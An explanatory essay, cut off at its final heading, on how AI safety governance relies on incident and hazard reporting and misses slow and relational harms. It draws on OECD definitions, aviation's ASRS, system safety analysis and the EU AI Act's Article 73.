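# Why AI safety governance focuses on incidents and hazards, and what it leaves out of view

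## What incidents, hazards, slow harms and relational effects are

AI safety governance consists of the laws, standards and reporting schemes that governments and companies use to try to prevent AI systems from doing harm. Much of it rests on two concepts, incidents and hazards. An incident is an occurrence in which an AI system led to harm. A hazard is an occurrence that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. Rules built on these concepts capture some harms much more readily than others.

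On 23 January 2026 a driverless car operated by Waymo, a robotaxi company, struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It happened during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, according to the investigation file of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed its mandatory report on 28 January, and the agency opened an investigation. The child stood up and walked to the sidewalk, and Waymo later reported minor injuries, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

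Now suppose that over the same year a million people each come to rely on a chatbot a little more. One starts checking every awkward email with it, and another stops ringing a friend for advice. Some of these people are probably better off. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, cite research in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions. But if the overall effect turns out to be bad, no regulator will hear of it the way NHTSA heard of the crash, because there is no single event to report.

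### The OECD's definitions

Much later work on AI incidents borrows its vocabulary from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out its definitions after a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of at least one of these kinds:

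- injury to people or damage to their health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A serious AI incident involves more severe forms of the same harms, such as death, serious damage to someone's health, or serious and irreversible disruption to infrastructure. An AI disaster is more severe still. It disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

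An AI hazard is defined in the same way as an incident, except that the AI system "could plausibly lead" to the harm. The definition covers events as well as features of a system's design, training and operating context. Perset and Aranda also count near misses as hazards, because a near miss could have become an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, instead counts a "near harm event" as an incident, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out. Two organisations can therefore classify the same near miss differently, which is one reason their totals are not comparable.

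A petition about Tesla's robotaxis gives a fairly pure example of a hazard. In October 2026 NHTSA (2026) opened a file on the allegation that the cars exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The file covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists four reports, no crashes and no injuries. If the allegation is true, the speeding is a hazard under the OECD's definition. A near miss would require a further event, such as a child jumping clear of a car.

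### Acting after the event and acting before it

An incident-based regime acts after something has gone wrong. Someone reports the event, an authority investigates it, and the responsible company corrects the fault. The American rules for automated vehicles work this way. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. They must report the most severe within five days and the rest monthly, even if they have not verified the information or disagree with it. If the agency finds a safety defect, it can have the vehicles repaired or taken off the road, and it can later check whether a repair worked. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), federal regulators were checking a Waymo software fix in November 2026, after reports continued of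 its cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The review covered nearly 2,900 robotaxis.

Under a hazard-based regime, lawmakers or companies act before anyone gets hurt. They identify a source of harm, set a threshold and add safeguards. In a school zone, for example, the source of harm is fast traffic near children, the threshold is the speed limit, and the safeguards include signs and crossing guards. A driver who exceeds the limit breaks the rule whether or not a child is in the road. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes the method for AI as classifying systems, anticipating the harms they might do, and imposing controls in proportion to the presumed impact.

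In practice, regulators handle incidents and hazards together. NHTSA handles both the Waymo crash and the Tesla petition, and it collects crash reports partly to find defects before they hurt someone else.

The incident-based approach is attractive when a technology is new. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting can reveal unforeseen harms without requiring regulators to specify in advance which harms to look for. It also places little burden on companies, which only have to report when something happens. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* objects that hazard-based rules, by contrast, assume someone can identify and list the harms of AI beforehand, by essentially linear reasoning. Incident reporting doesn't require anyone to predict a harm, but someone still has to recognise it when it occurs. The California report treats incident reporting as a complement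 to large-scale studies and randomised trials.

Incident reports also leave out how much a system is used, which readers need to know to interpret them. NHTSA does not require companies to submit the size of their fleets or the miles they drive, and it warns that its crash counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure. A company with twice as many crashes as its rival may have driven four times as far. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur"; depending on the harm, analysts might measure it in people, uses or decisions. Total harm is exposure multiplied by the harm per unit of exposure. If use of a system grows tenfold while its rate of harm halves, the system is safer per use, but total harm has grown fivefold. A raw count of reports mixes exposure and the rate of harm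 with people's willingness to report.

Wide exposure also makes very small effects worth worrying about. As a made-up example, if growing reliance on a chatbot left one user in ten thousand seriously worse off, a million users would include about a hundred such people, who would have no reason to know of one another.

### What both kinds of regime presuppose

The following five conditions are implicit in the forms, deadlines and duties that regulators use, though no statute lists them together. Hazard-based rules rely on them nearly as much as incident-based rules do.

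1. A bounded event. The Santa Monica collision has a date and a place. The American order even bounds the software's involvement, since a crash counts only if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it. In a hazard-based regime the crossing of a threshold plays the same part. Growing reliance on a chatbot has no such moment. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem when an AI incident begins and ends, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people.

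2. A departure from normal working. Some malfunction, error or misuse sets the occasion apart from ordinary operation. The crash itself fits this condition awkwardly, because Waymo maintained, as Axios reported, that its car performed exactly as planned. NHTSA can still ask whether the plan was good enough for a school street at drop-off time. With the chatbot there may be no lapse to ask about, since every reply could be accurate and polite.

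3. An identifiable victim or loss. In Santa Monica this was the child. Among a million chatbot users most may have lost nothing, and Li and colleagues warn that an average can conceal a subgroup that did. Someone must also decide what counts as a loss, which is harder for a change of habit than for a bruise.

4. A traceable cause. An investigator can work back from the harm to whatever produced it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, which would have them report "the chain of events" behind a serious incident together with a root cause analysis. Li and colleagues give an example that resists this treatment. If a person grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both.

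5. Someone able and obliged to report. Waymo is both: the order names it, and its cars record what happens around them. Ability and obligation can separate even on the road. Makers of cars with partial driver assistance must report certain crashes too, but NHTSA acknowledges that they may never learn of one unless the owner contacts them. A chatbot company holds the conversations and sees little of the rest of a user's life. The user sees the rest of it, may not notice the change, and owes nobody a report.

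A harm that fails one of these conditions can still get a regulator's attention, as the Waymo crash did even though it did not clearly meet the second. The chatbot example fails all or nearly all five. If it were harmful, neither kind of regime would be likely to detect the harm, though failing the conditions does not establish that it is harmful.

### Slow harm and relational effects

The chatbot example combines two properties that are easily confused. The first is slowness, meaning that the harm accumulates through many small effects, none serious enough for anyone to report on its own. The idea has a precedent in environmental writing. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, Nixon (2011) gave the name "slow violence" to destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, such as the build-up of toxins, and contrasted it with the usual picture of violence as "event focused,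 time bound, and body bound".

Li and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no content rule. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts, and the person finds it harder to consider alternatives. The example is an illustration, and they give no evidence that it is common. They also insist that repeated use is not in itself a harm. To establish harm, an investigator has to name an adverse outcome and show that the use contributed to it.

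They also point out that accumulated harm is more than the sum of small failures. An answer can seem more credible when it is repeated, and facts that a user disclosed separately can reveal much more in combination. A reviewer who finds every reply acceptable has therefore not shown that the sequence is safe.

A relational effect is a change in how people relate to an AI system, to one another or to institutions, as distinct from damage to one person or thing. It may be good, bad or neutral. One example is a doctor learning to trust a reliable diagnostic tool. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) uses the narrower term "relational harms" for cases in which emotionally responsive AI systems displace or reorganise people's attachments and so weaken the conditions for mutual relationships. Some of the harm then falls on third parties. If a chatbot user stops calling a friend, the friend is affected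 without having chosen the chatbot and may never have used one. An assessment that looks only at users will miss that loss.

Slow harms need not be relational. An assistant might gather small pieces of personal information over two years until the resulting profile reveals a medical condition. That harm builds up gradually, but it is a loss of privacy for one person and could occur without changing that person's relationships.

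Relational effects can be sudden. In 2023 students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which then circulated in the students' messaging groups. None of the girls depicted had used the app. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, include the case among 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. They classify it as a harm to dignity and social identity rather than a psychological harm, because it lies in how others see the girls. Incident reporting can register a case like this, or at least the part that concerns the images, because there was a recognisable event with identifiable victims. Slowness seems to be a greater obstacle to reporting than the relational nature of an effect, and relational effects are hardest to see when they are also slow.

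### A broad definition and a narrower practice

None of this is clearly outside the OECD's definition, since a "circumstance" need not be sudden. Perset and Aranda explain that they chose the words "series of events" partly because smaller incidents could accumulate into a serious one, and that the harm from a serious incident can be "prolonged over time". In their annex, they distinguish one-off harms from cumulative effects and count damage to a community's social fabric as a harm to the public interest. However, the accumulation they describe is of smaller *incidents*, each already harmful enough to qualify as one, whereas many slow harms would build up from effects too slight to meet the definition individually.

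Reporting practice is narrower than the definition. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, turned the definition into a form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The form has a field for the date of first known occurrence but none for how long a harm lasted or whether it was cumulative, although a submitter could describe either in free text. It lists overreliance as one possible link between an AI system and an incident, so reliance is recorded when it has led to a particular bad decision. The example given is a physician who accepts a wrong treatment that a diagnostic tool suggested.

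Other schemes are narrower still. The OECD's own monitor draws on news reports and grades severity mostly by physical harm. AIAAIC, another public repository, defines an incident as a "sudden" event, and the European Union's AI Act requires reporting only for serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that counting incidents is inadequate for harms too diffuse or too private for anyone to report, and that for these harms regulators need population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

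## Aviation reporting, the model for AI incident rules

Despite these gaps, proposals for AI rules keep coming back to incident reporting, and the example they cite most often is American aviation. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as the gold standard for voluntary reporting, though they doubt it would transfer easily to AI.

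### How the system arose and how it works

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington on instruments, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline (United, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*) had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that it had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

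The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975. The FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, and it recognised that this would discourage people from reporting to it, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. So it asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power over pilots, to run the system. NASA had its own reason to agree, since the reports would give its researchers a steady supply of data on human error, as NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains. NASA began running the system on 15 April 1976, with FAA funding.

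The protection for reporters has two parts, both set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that governs the scheme. The first is confidentiality. NASA does not give the FAA anything that would identify a reporter, and a federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. The second matters when the FAA learns of a violation from some other source. It may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person meets four conditions:

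- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

Accidents and crimes fall outside the protection altogether. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

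ASRS analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. Two of them screen each report within five working days, and they may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and destroys the original. If the report describes a hazard, ASRS has no authority to correct it, but the analysts can send an anonymised alert to whoever does. In 2023, ASRS sent an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport replied that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway.

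ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. NASA counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts over fifty years, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. Most reports are therefore useful mainly in bulk, through a public database, a newsletter and research studies. NASA says that ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. It also says that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

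### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Aviation reporting works partly because plane crashes are rare and easy to recognise. Some AI failures are just as easy to recognise, such as Wei and Heim's example of a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Others look like ordinary use, and the person harmed may never connect the harm with the AI system. Because crashes are rare, aviation relies heavily on near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, and an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events, but they do not claim to know the ratio for AI.

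Aviation also has a clear definition of normal operation. A pilot has an assigned route and altitude, and can usually tell afterwards that the aircraft left them. A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent, so someone has to decide which of its answers count as departures from normal operation. Vague criteria cause problems even in simpler cases. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that told US regulators that suspected faults were unrelated to safety, one of which later recalled vehicles for those faults. In another example, some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting, and companies did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

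Flights and flying hours are counted, and radar records where aircraft were, so an analyst can compare the number of reports with the amount of flying or check reports against the radar data. AI companies could count conversations or completed tasks, but someone who reports a harmful answer does not have those counts. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to share even technical information about their models.

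The difference in reporters may matter more. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the reports in February 2026, and most of the rest came from private pilots, flight attendants and other aviation workers. These people have the training to recognise a problem. Many also hold licences that the FAA could suspend, so its offer of leniency gives them a reason to report. Chatbot users face no such penalty, so immunity would give them no reason to report. Users also tend to complain to companies. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. The closest counterparts to pilots are probably the AI companies' employees, but they have almost no unions, and unions help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

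Finally, aviation has an independent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines the causes of accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate airlines. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation between operators, regulators and investigators, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Outside transport, little of this system exists for AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) observes that aviation inspired the AI Incident Database, but that the database depends on press reports, which usually contain too little technical detail for engineers. The paper describes one exception. After an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian, official investigators published their findings, from which a researcher identified 24 separate sources of risk. So people can learn a great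 deal from AI incidents if somebody with access investigates them.

Even these conditions may not be enough. Railways also have trained staff, scheduled journeys and unmistakable accidents, which the NTSB investigates. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for railways, modelled on ASRS, but by 2022 only 23 of some 800 US railway companies had joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim think AI developers, who compete fiercely, could be just as hard to recruit. They add that close cooperation between the FAA and airlines helped ASRS, but similar cooperation in AI might lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

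### Reporting to learn and reporting to hold someone responsible

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, medicine and rail, and derived seven choices that the designer of such a system has to make. Their definition of an incident includes near misses, unlike the OECD's. The table applies their scheme to ASRS.

| Design choice | Options in Wei and Heim's scheme | ASRS |
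|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Mostly aviation workers, to a body that does not regulate them |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
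| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing, including alerts |

The choice of goal constrains most of the other choices in designing a reporting system. A pilot who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake, but a regulator who wants to penalise a company needs to know which company was involved. Wei and Heim find that few systems serve both goals, and they suggest that governments may need separate systems. Mandatory schemes usually cover severe harm, while voluntary schemes cover near misses and smaller problems.

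Accountability can also improve safety. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. An AI incident scheme that copied only aviation's non-punitive reporting would lose that effect.

European aviation law combines the two approaches more closely. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that it has both mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and protects people who report from punishment. The paper suggests something similar for the duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act. The comparison is limited because aviation's leniency is largely for individuals who admit honest mistakes, while the AI Act's duty falls on companies. It is less obvious that a company should escape a penalty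 because it reported harm from a product it chose to sell.

None of this shows that AI needs an incident reporting system. Wei and Heim say that they did not weigh the costs and benefits of one, and that other methods might work better for learning or accountability.

### Other reasons to govern by events

Incident-based rules appeal partly because of aviation's success and partly because events are easier to prove in court. Someone suing for negligence generally has to show a fault, a loss and a causal link between them, and a crash leaves wreckage, records and often witnesses. Harm that builds up slowly can also be proved, but it can take decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* dates robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer to the 1950s. The first US rule requiring a warning on cigarette packets followed in 1966, and the main settlement between tobacco companies and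 the states came only in 1998. Lawyers and scientists proved the harm without being able to point to a single incident, although the companies spent much of that time casting doubt on the evidence.

Regulators can also justify acting more easily after an event, because they don't have to defend a forecast. This makes intervention easier to accept for people who worry about overregulation. But regulators may wait for a crash before they act. According to NASA, the need for a national system of incident data came up in 1958, at hearings on the law that created the FAA. The system opened 18 years later, after the crash of TWA Flight 514.

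Engineers can examine the parts of an event and change them. The crew of TWA 514 misread a specific approach clearance, and Los Angeles airport could repaint a specific marking. A finding that people rely on chatbots somewhat more than last year may be important, but engineers can't learn from it what to change.

People with different values can often agree on which events to prevent. Supporters and opponents of driverless cars both want the cars to avoid hitting children. The California report makes a related point, that reporting works best for risks that regulators and industry share an interest in reducing. The consensus around incidents exists partly because more contested harms have been left out. Agreement is harder to reach on rights, and Wei and Heim found that most reporting systems do not handle both safety and rights incidents. It would be harder still on emotional reliance, which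 some users would call a benefit.

### Accidents as failures of control

Some safety researchers think that even physical accidents fit the incident model badly. The best-known is Nancy Leveson, an engineer who works in system safety, the study of accidents in complex systems that depend on software. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and a system can be dangerous even when every component works as intended. Another is that most accidents can't be adequately described as a chain of events, each causing the next. Investigators who look for such a chain tend to stop at a broken part or a person's error, and miss how the organisation made that error likely.

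Leveson looks instead for constraints, meaning limits on how a system may behave, and asks who was supposed to enforce them. A constraint can be a physical barrier, a rule, or a habit of speaking up about problems. Its enforcer, called a controller, may be a machine, a person or an institution. Dobbe writes that a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and an accurate model of how it works. Accidents often occur when the controller's model no longer matches reality.

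A recent aviation disaster illustrates the argument better than many AI cases do. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found no mechanical failure in either aircraft that contributed to the collision, and the crews were qualified. The airliner's collision-avoidance system worked as designed, which meant withholding its strongest alerts at low altitude, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach.

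In Dobbe's terms, the FAA had a goal and the power to redraw the route, but it failed to use what it could observe. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress as the board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026) reported that a helicopter flying at the route's maximum height over the river's eastern shore would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner landing on the runway in question. ASRS and several other systems already held reports of close calls. One programme for pilots contained 85 from February 2020 to October 2024, about 18 a year. Radar data, which cover a somewhat different period and set of encounters, showed helicopters on two routes coming within 500 feet of airliners 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. An automated FAA system flagged 874 events around the airport over roughly three years, and reviewers classified none of them as a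 near midair collision. Homendy attributes this partly to reviewers checking whether anyone had broken a rule instead of looking for risk.

A working group formed after an earlier near miss had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The FAA did not do so, although aviation's widely admired reporting system had gathered warnings. It took the relevant section off its charts only on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision.

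Dobbe applies the same reasoning to a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, when a car in "Autopilot" mode drove into a lorry crossing the road. In its first statement, Tesla stressed that neither the driver nor the software had detected the lorry. The NTSB also found that the design let drivers disengage for long periods, and that the system was not designed to recognise crossing traffic. These findings suggest constraints that an investigator who looked only at the driver's error would miss, such as allowing the feature only where its blind spots cannot cause a crash.

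System safety analysis therefore does not require a malfunction, a single traceable cause, or an accident that has already happened. Incident rules usually presuppose the first two. Analysts can start from a loss they want to prevent and work back to hazards, which Leveson defines as states that would lead to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. Her definition is stricter than the OECD's "could plausibly lead" and more useful to a designer, because it identifies states the system should never enter.

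But the analysts still have to agree on what counts as a loss. They could name a doctor's declining skill as one, then ask who monitors it and who can intervene. They would have more trouble with a gradual change in a million people's friendships. Those people may disagree about whether they have lost anything, and no single controller can observe the change or would have an obvious right to correct it. Dobbe's main examples are all harms that people had already recognised when he wrote.

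## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Article 3(49) defines which harms count as serious incidents, and Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report them to the authorities. "High-risk" is a legal category, which includes software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan, according to *AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, the EU's executive.

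The two articles are short and leave several important words undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, is the fullest official account of what they mean.

### The four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results.

One kind of serious incident involves a death or serious harm to someone's health. The Commission would count a hospital stay, a chronic disease, or a psychological disease that prevents day-to-day functioning as serious harm. These diseases can take years to develop, so harm does not have to be sudden to qualify.

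A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts as a serious incident. The Commission interprets "irreversible" narrowly. Its examples include contaminated water, patient records that nobody can reconstruct, and a rail junction that would take years to replace. A power cut repaired the next day would probably not qualify on this ground.

The Act also covers infringements of EU laws meant to protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Unlike the other three parts of the definition, this one does not include the word "serious", so read literally it would make every infringement reportable. The Commission prefers a narrow reading, under which companies would report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's bill of rights). It argues that authorities would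 otherwise receive many reports that called for no action.

The last is serious harm to property or the environment. For property, the Commission suggests that the damage should at least exceed 5% of the purchase price to count as serious. For the environment, it would consider how long the damage lasts and whether it is reversible.

This list is close to the OECD's but omits harm to communities, the category that would most naturally include a change in people's relationships. The Act's duty also excludes hazards and near misses, since an incident must have led to one of the four results.

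Another difference is that the OECD's definition covers harm from the mere use of an AI system, whereas the Act refers to "an incident or malfunctioning". The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to meet the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. If a system does harm while working exactly as its provider planned and documented, the provider would probably have nothing to report.

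### Who reports, and how quickly

The duty falls mainly on the provider, the body that develops a system and puts it on the market. If a software company sells a hiring tool to a supermarket, the software company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives these deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

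- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a category explained below;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

These deadlines are outer limits, and a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. It may send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

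Deployers have a smaller role, and job applicants have no duty to report. A supermarket that identified a serious incident would have to tell the software company immediately, and then the authorities. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the supermarket could not reach the company, it would take over the company's duties.

Many industries already have reporting rules, and the Act defers to them. Cars and aircraft are outside Article 73, so it would not require a report of a crash like Waymo's in Santa Monica. Makers of AI medical devices have to report only infringements of fundamental rights under the Act, because medical device law already covers injuries. The Commission would apply the same limit to much critical infrastructure, and to lenders that already report technology failures under EU financial rules. In these sectors, Article 73 would mainly require reports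 of discrimination and invasions of privacy. The fundamental rights category therefore matters more than its place in the list suggests, and it is also the vaguest of the four.

### What is in force

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now as follows.

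| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most bans on particular practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 73 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

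Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the postponement covers only three sections of the Act. Article 73 is not in any of them, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so the most natural reading is that the reporting duty exists but does not yet cover any systems.

Even after 2027, the reporting duty will not cover every system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a company has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without complying, as long as the design does not change. The exemption is a reasonable way to limit costs, but the systems that have had the longest time to cause slow harm are the most likely to be exempt. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended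 for public authorities. That date would matter for a system like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

The guidance is also late. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission released the draft that September. Its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December 2026, so the draft's interpretations of the Act remain provisional.

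### Causes and widespread infringements

The Commission proposes what lawyers call a "but for" test. A malfunction caused a harm if, without the malfunction, the harm would probably not have occurred in the form it did.

An AI system can also cause a serious incident indirectly, through a human decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and a doctor who relies on the analysis chooses the wrong treatment and harms the patient. In others, a lender refuses a loan because a credit scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable, or an employer never sees qualified candidates because a recruitment system discarded them for their gender or ethnicity. The provider would have to report such incidents even if a person made the final decision, but not if the harm came from a use that the provider had no reason to foresee.

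These examples show what counts as a cause, but a company may not have to report all of them. If the medical software is a medical device, the injury falls under medical device law. One wrongly refused loan is unlikely to be a serious incident, because it fits only the part of the definition about rights, which the Commission would reserve for large-scale infringements. The hiring example is more clearly reportable, since an employer that screens every applicant this way would be discriminating systematically.

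A widespread infringement is an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their "collective interests" in several member states. It may, for instance, harm people in at least two countries other than the one where it originated, or involve the same operator breaking the law in the same way in at least three countries at once. The Commission lists public health, environmental protection and the functioning of democratic institutions among the collective interests.

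The Commission would require a report of a widespread infringement only if it was also a serious incident. On this reading, the category shortens a deadline from 15 days to 2 but makes nothing new reportable, even though it seems to be the part of the Act best suited to slow harm. It requires no malfunction, and it concerns groups instead of individual victims. The wording of Article 73 leaves room for argument, because its first paragraph requires reports only of serious incidents, while its third mentions a widespread infringement *or* a disruption of infrastructure, as if either were enough.

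### A hypothetical credit model

In an invented example, a software company supplies a credit model to a bank. Over two years the bank uses it on 200,000 applications, 40,000 of them from people whose surnames are common in one region. These applicants would repay as reliably as everyone else, but the model approves 68% of them and 70% of the others. That means 800 more of them are refused than if they had been approved at the same rate as the others.

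This could reasonably be considered a serious incident. The Commission's examples of reportable infringements include a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region and a model whose use of postcodes leads to systemic refusals in minority neighbourhoods. The refusals would be an indirect effect of the scores, but indirect effects qualify. Forty thousand applicants is arguably a large scale. If the bank used the model in three countries, the provider might have only two days to report.

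It is unclear whether anything malfunctioned in this case, since the model may be as accurate as its documentation states. One could argue that it did malfunction, because the Commission counts misclassifications and 800 reliable borrowers were misclassified. But every credit model refuses some people who would have repaid, and a provider could reply that this one performed as expected. The gap is also much smaller than those in the Commission's examples, in which the system *excludes* a group. A lender might try to justify the factor that produced the gap, which EU equality law sometimes allows.

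The result of the causal test depends on whether it is applied to the group or to each member. The bank refused 12,800 of the 40,000 applicants, and would have refused 12,000 without the gap. The gap therefore caused 800 refusals, but the chance that it caused any one refusal, chosen at random, is one in sixteen. No applicant could show that they would probably have got the loan without the gap. An authority that examined the refusals as a group would find that the gap caused some of them, but one that examined each complaint separately might not. The Commission does not explain which approach it has in mind.

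Somebody must also notice the problem, because no reporting deadline starts until the bank or the provider becomes aware of it. The bank sees the decisions, but it may hold no data on its customers' ethnicity. The 2026 amendments allow deployers to process such data to check for bias, under strict conditions, but expressly do not require them to. The provider must look for bias and monitor its product after sale. These duties are probably the best hope of discovering the problem, but the provider may never see the bank's decisions.

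The incident also has no obvious date. In an average month the bank would handle about 8,300 applications, and a standard statistical test on that month's figures would detect a two-point gap only about one time in three. Over all 200,000 applications the gap would be unmistakable, and four months of combined figures would usually be enough to reveal it. Because the deadline runs from awareness of the incident and not from the incident itself, the missing date is a smaller problem than the lack of any requirement for someone at the bank to combine the figures.

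### Whether the duty reaches cumulative harm

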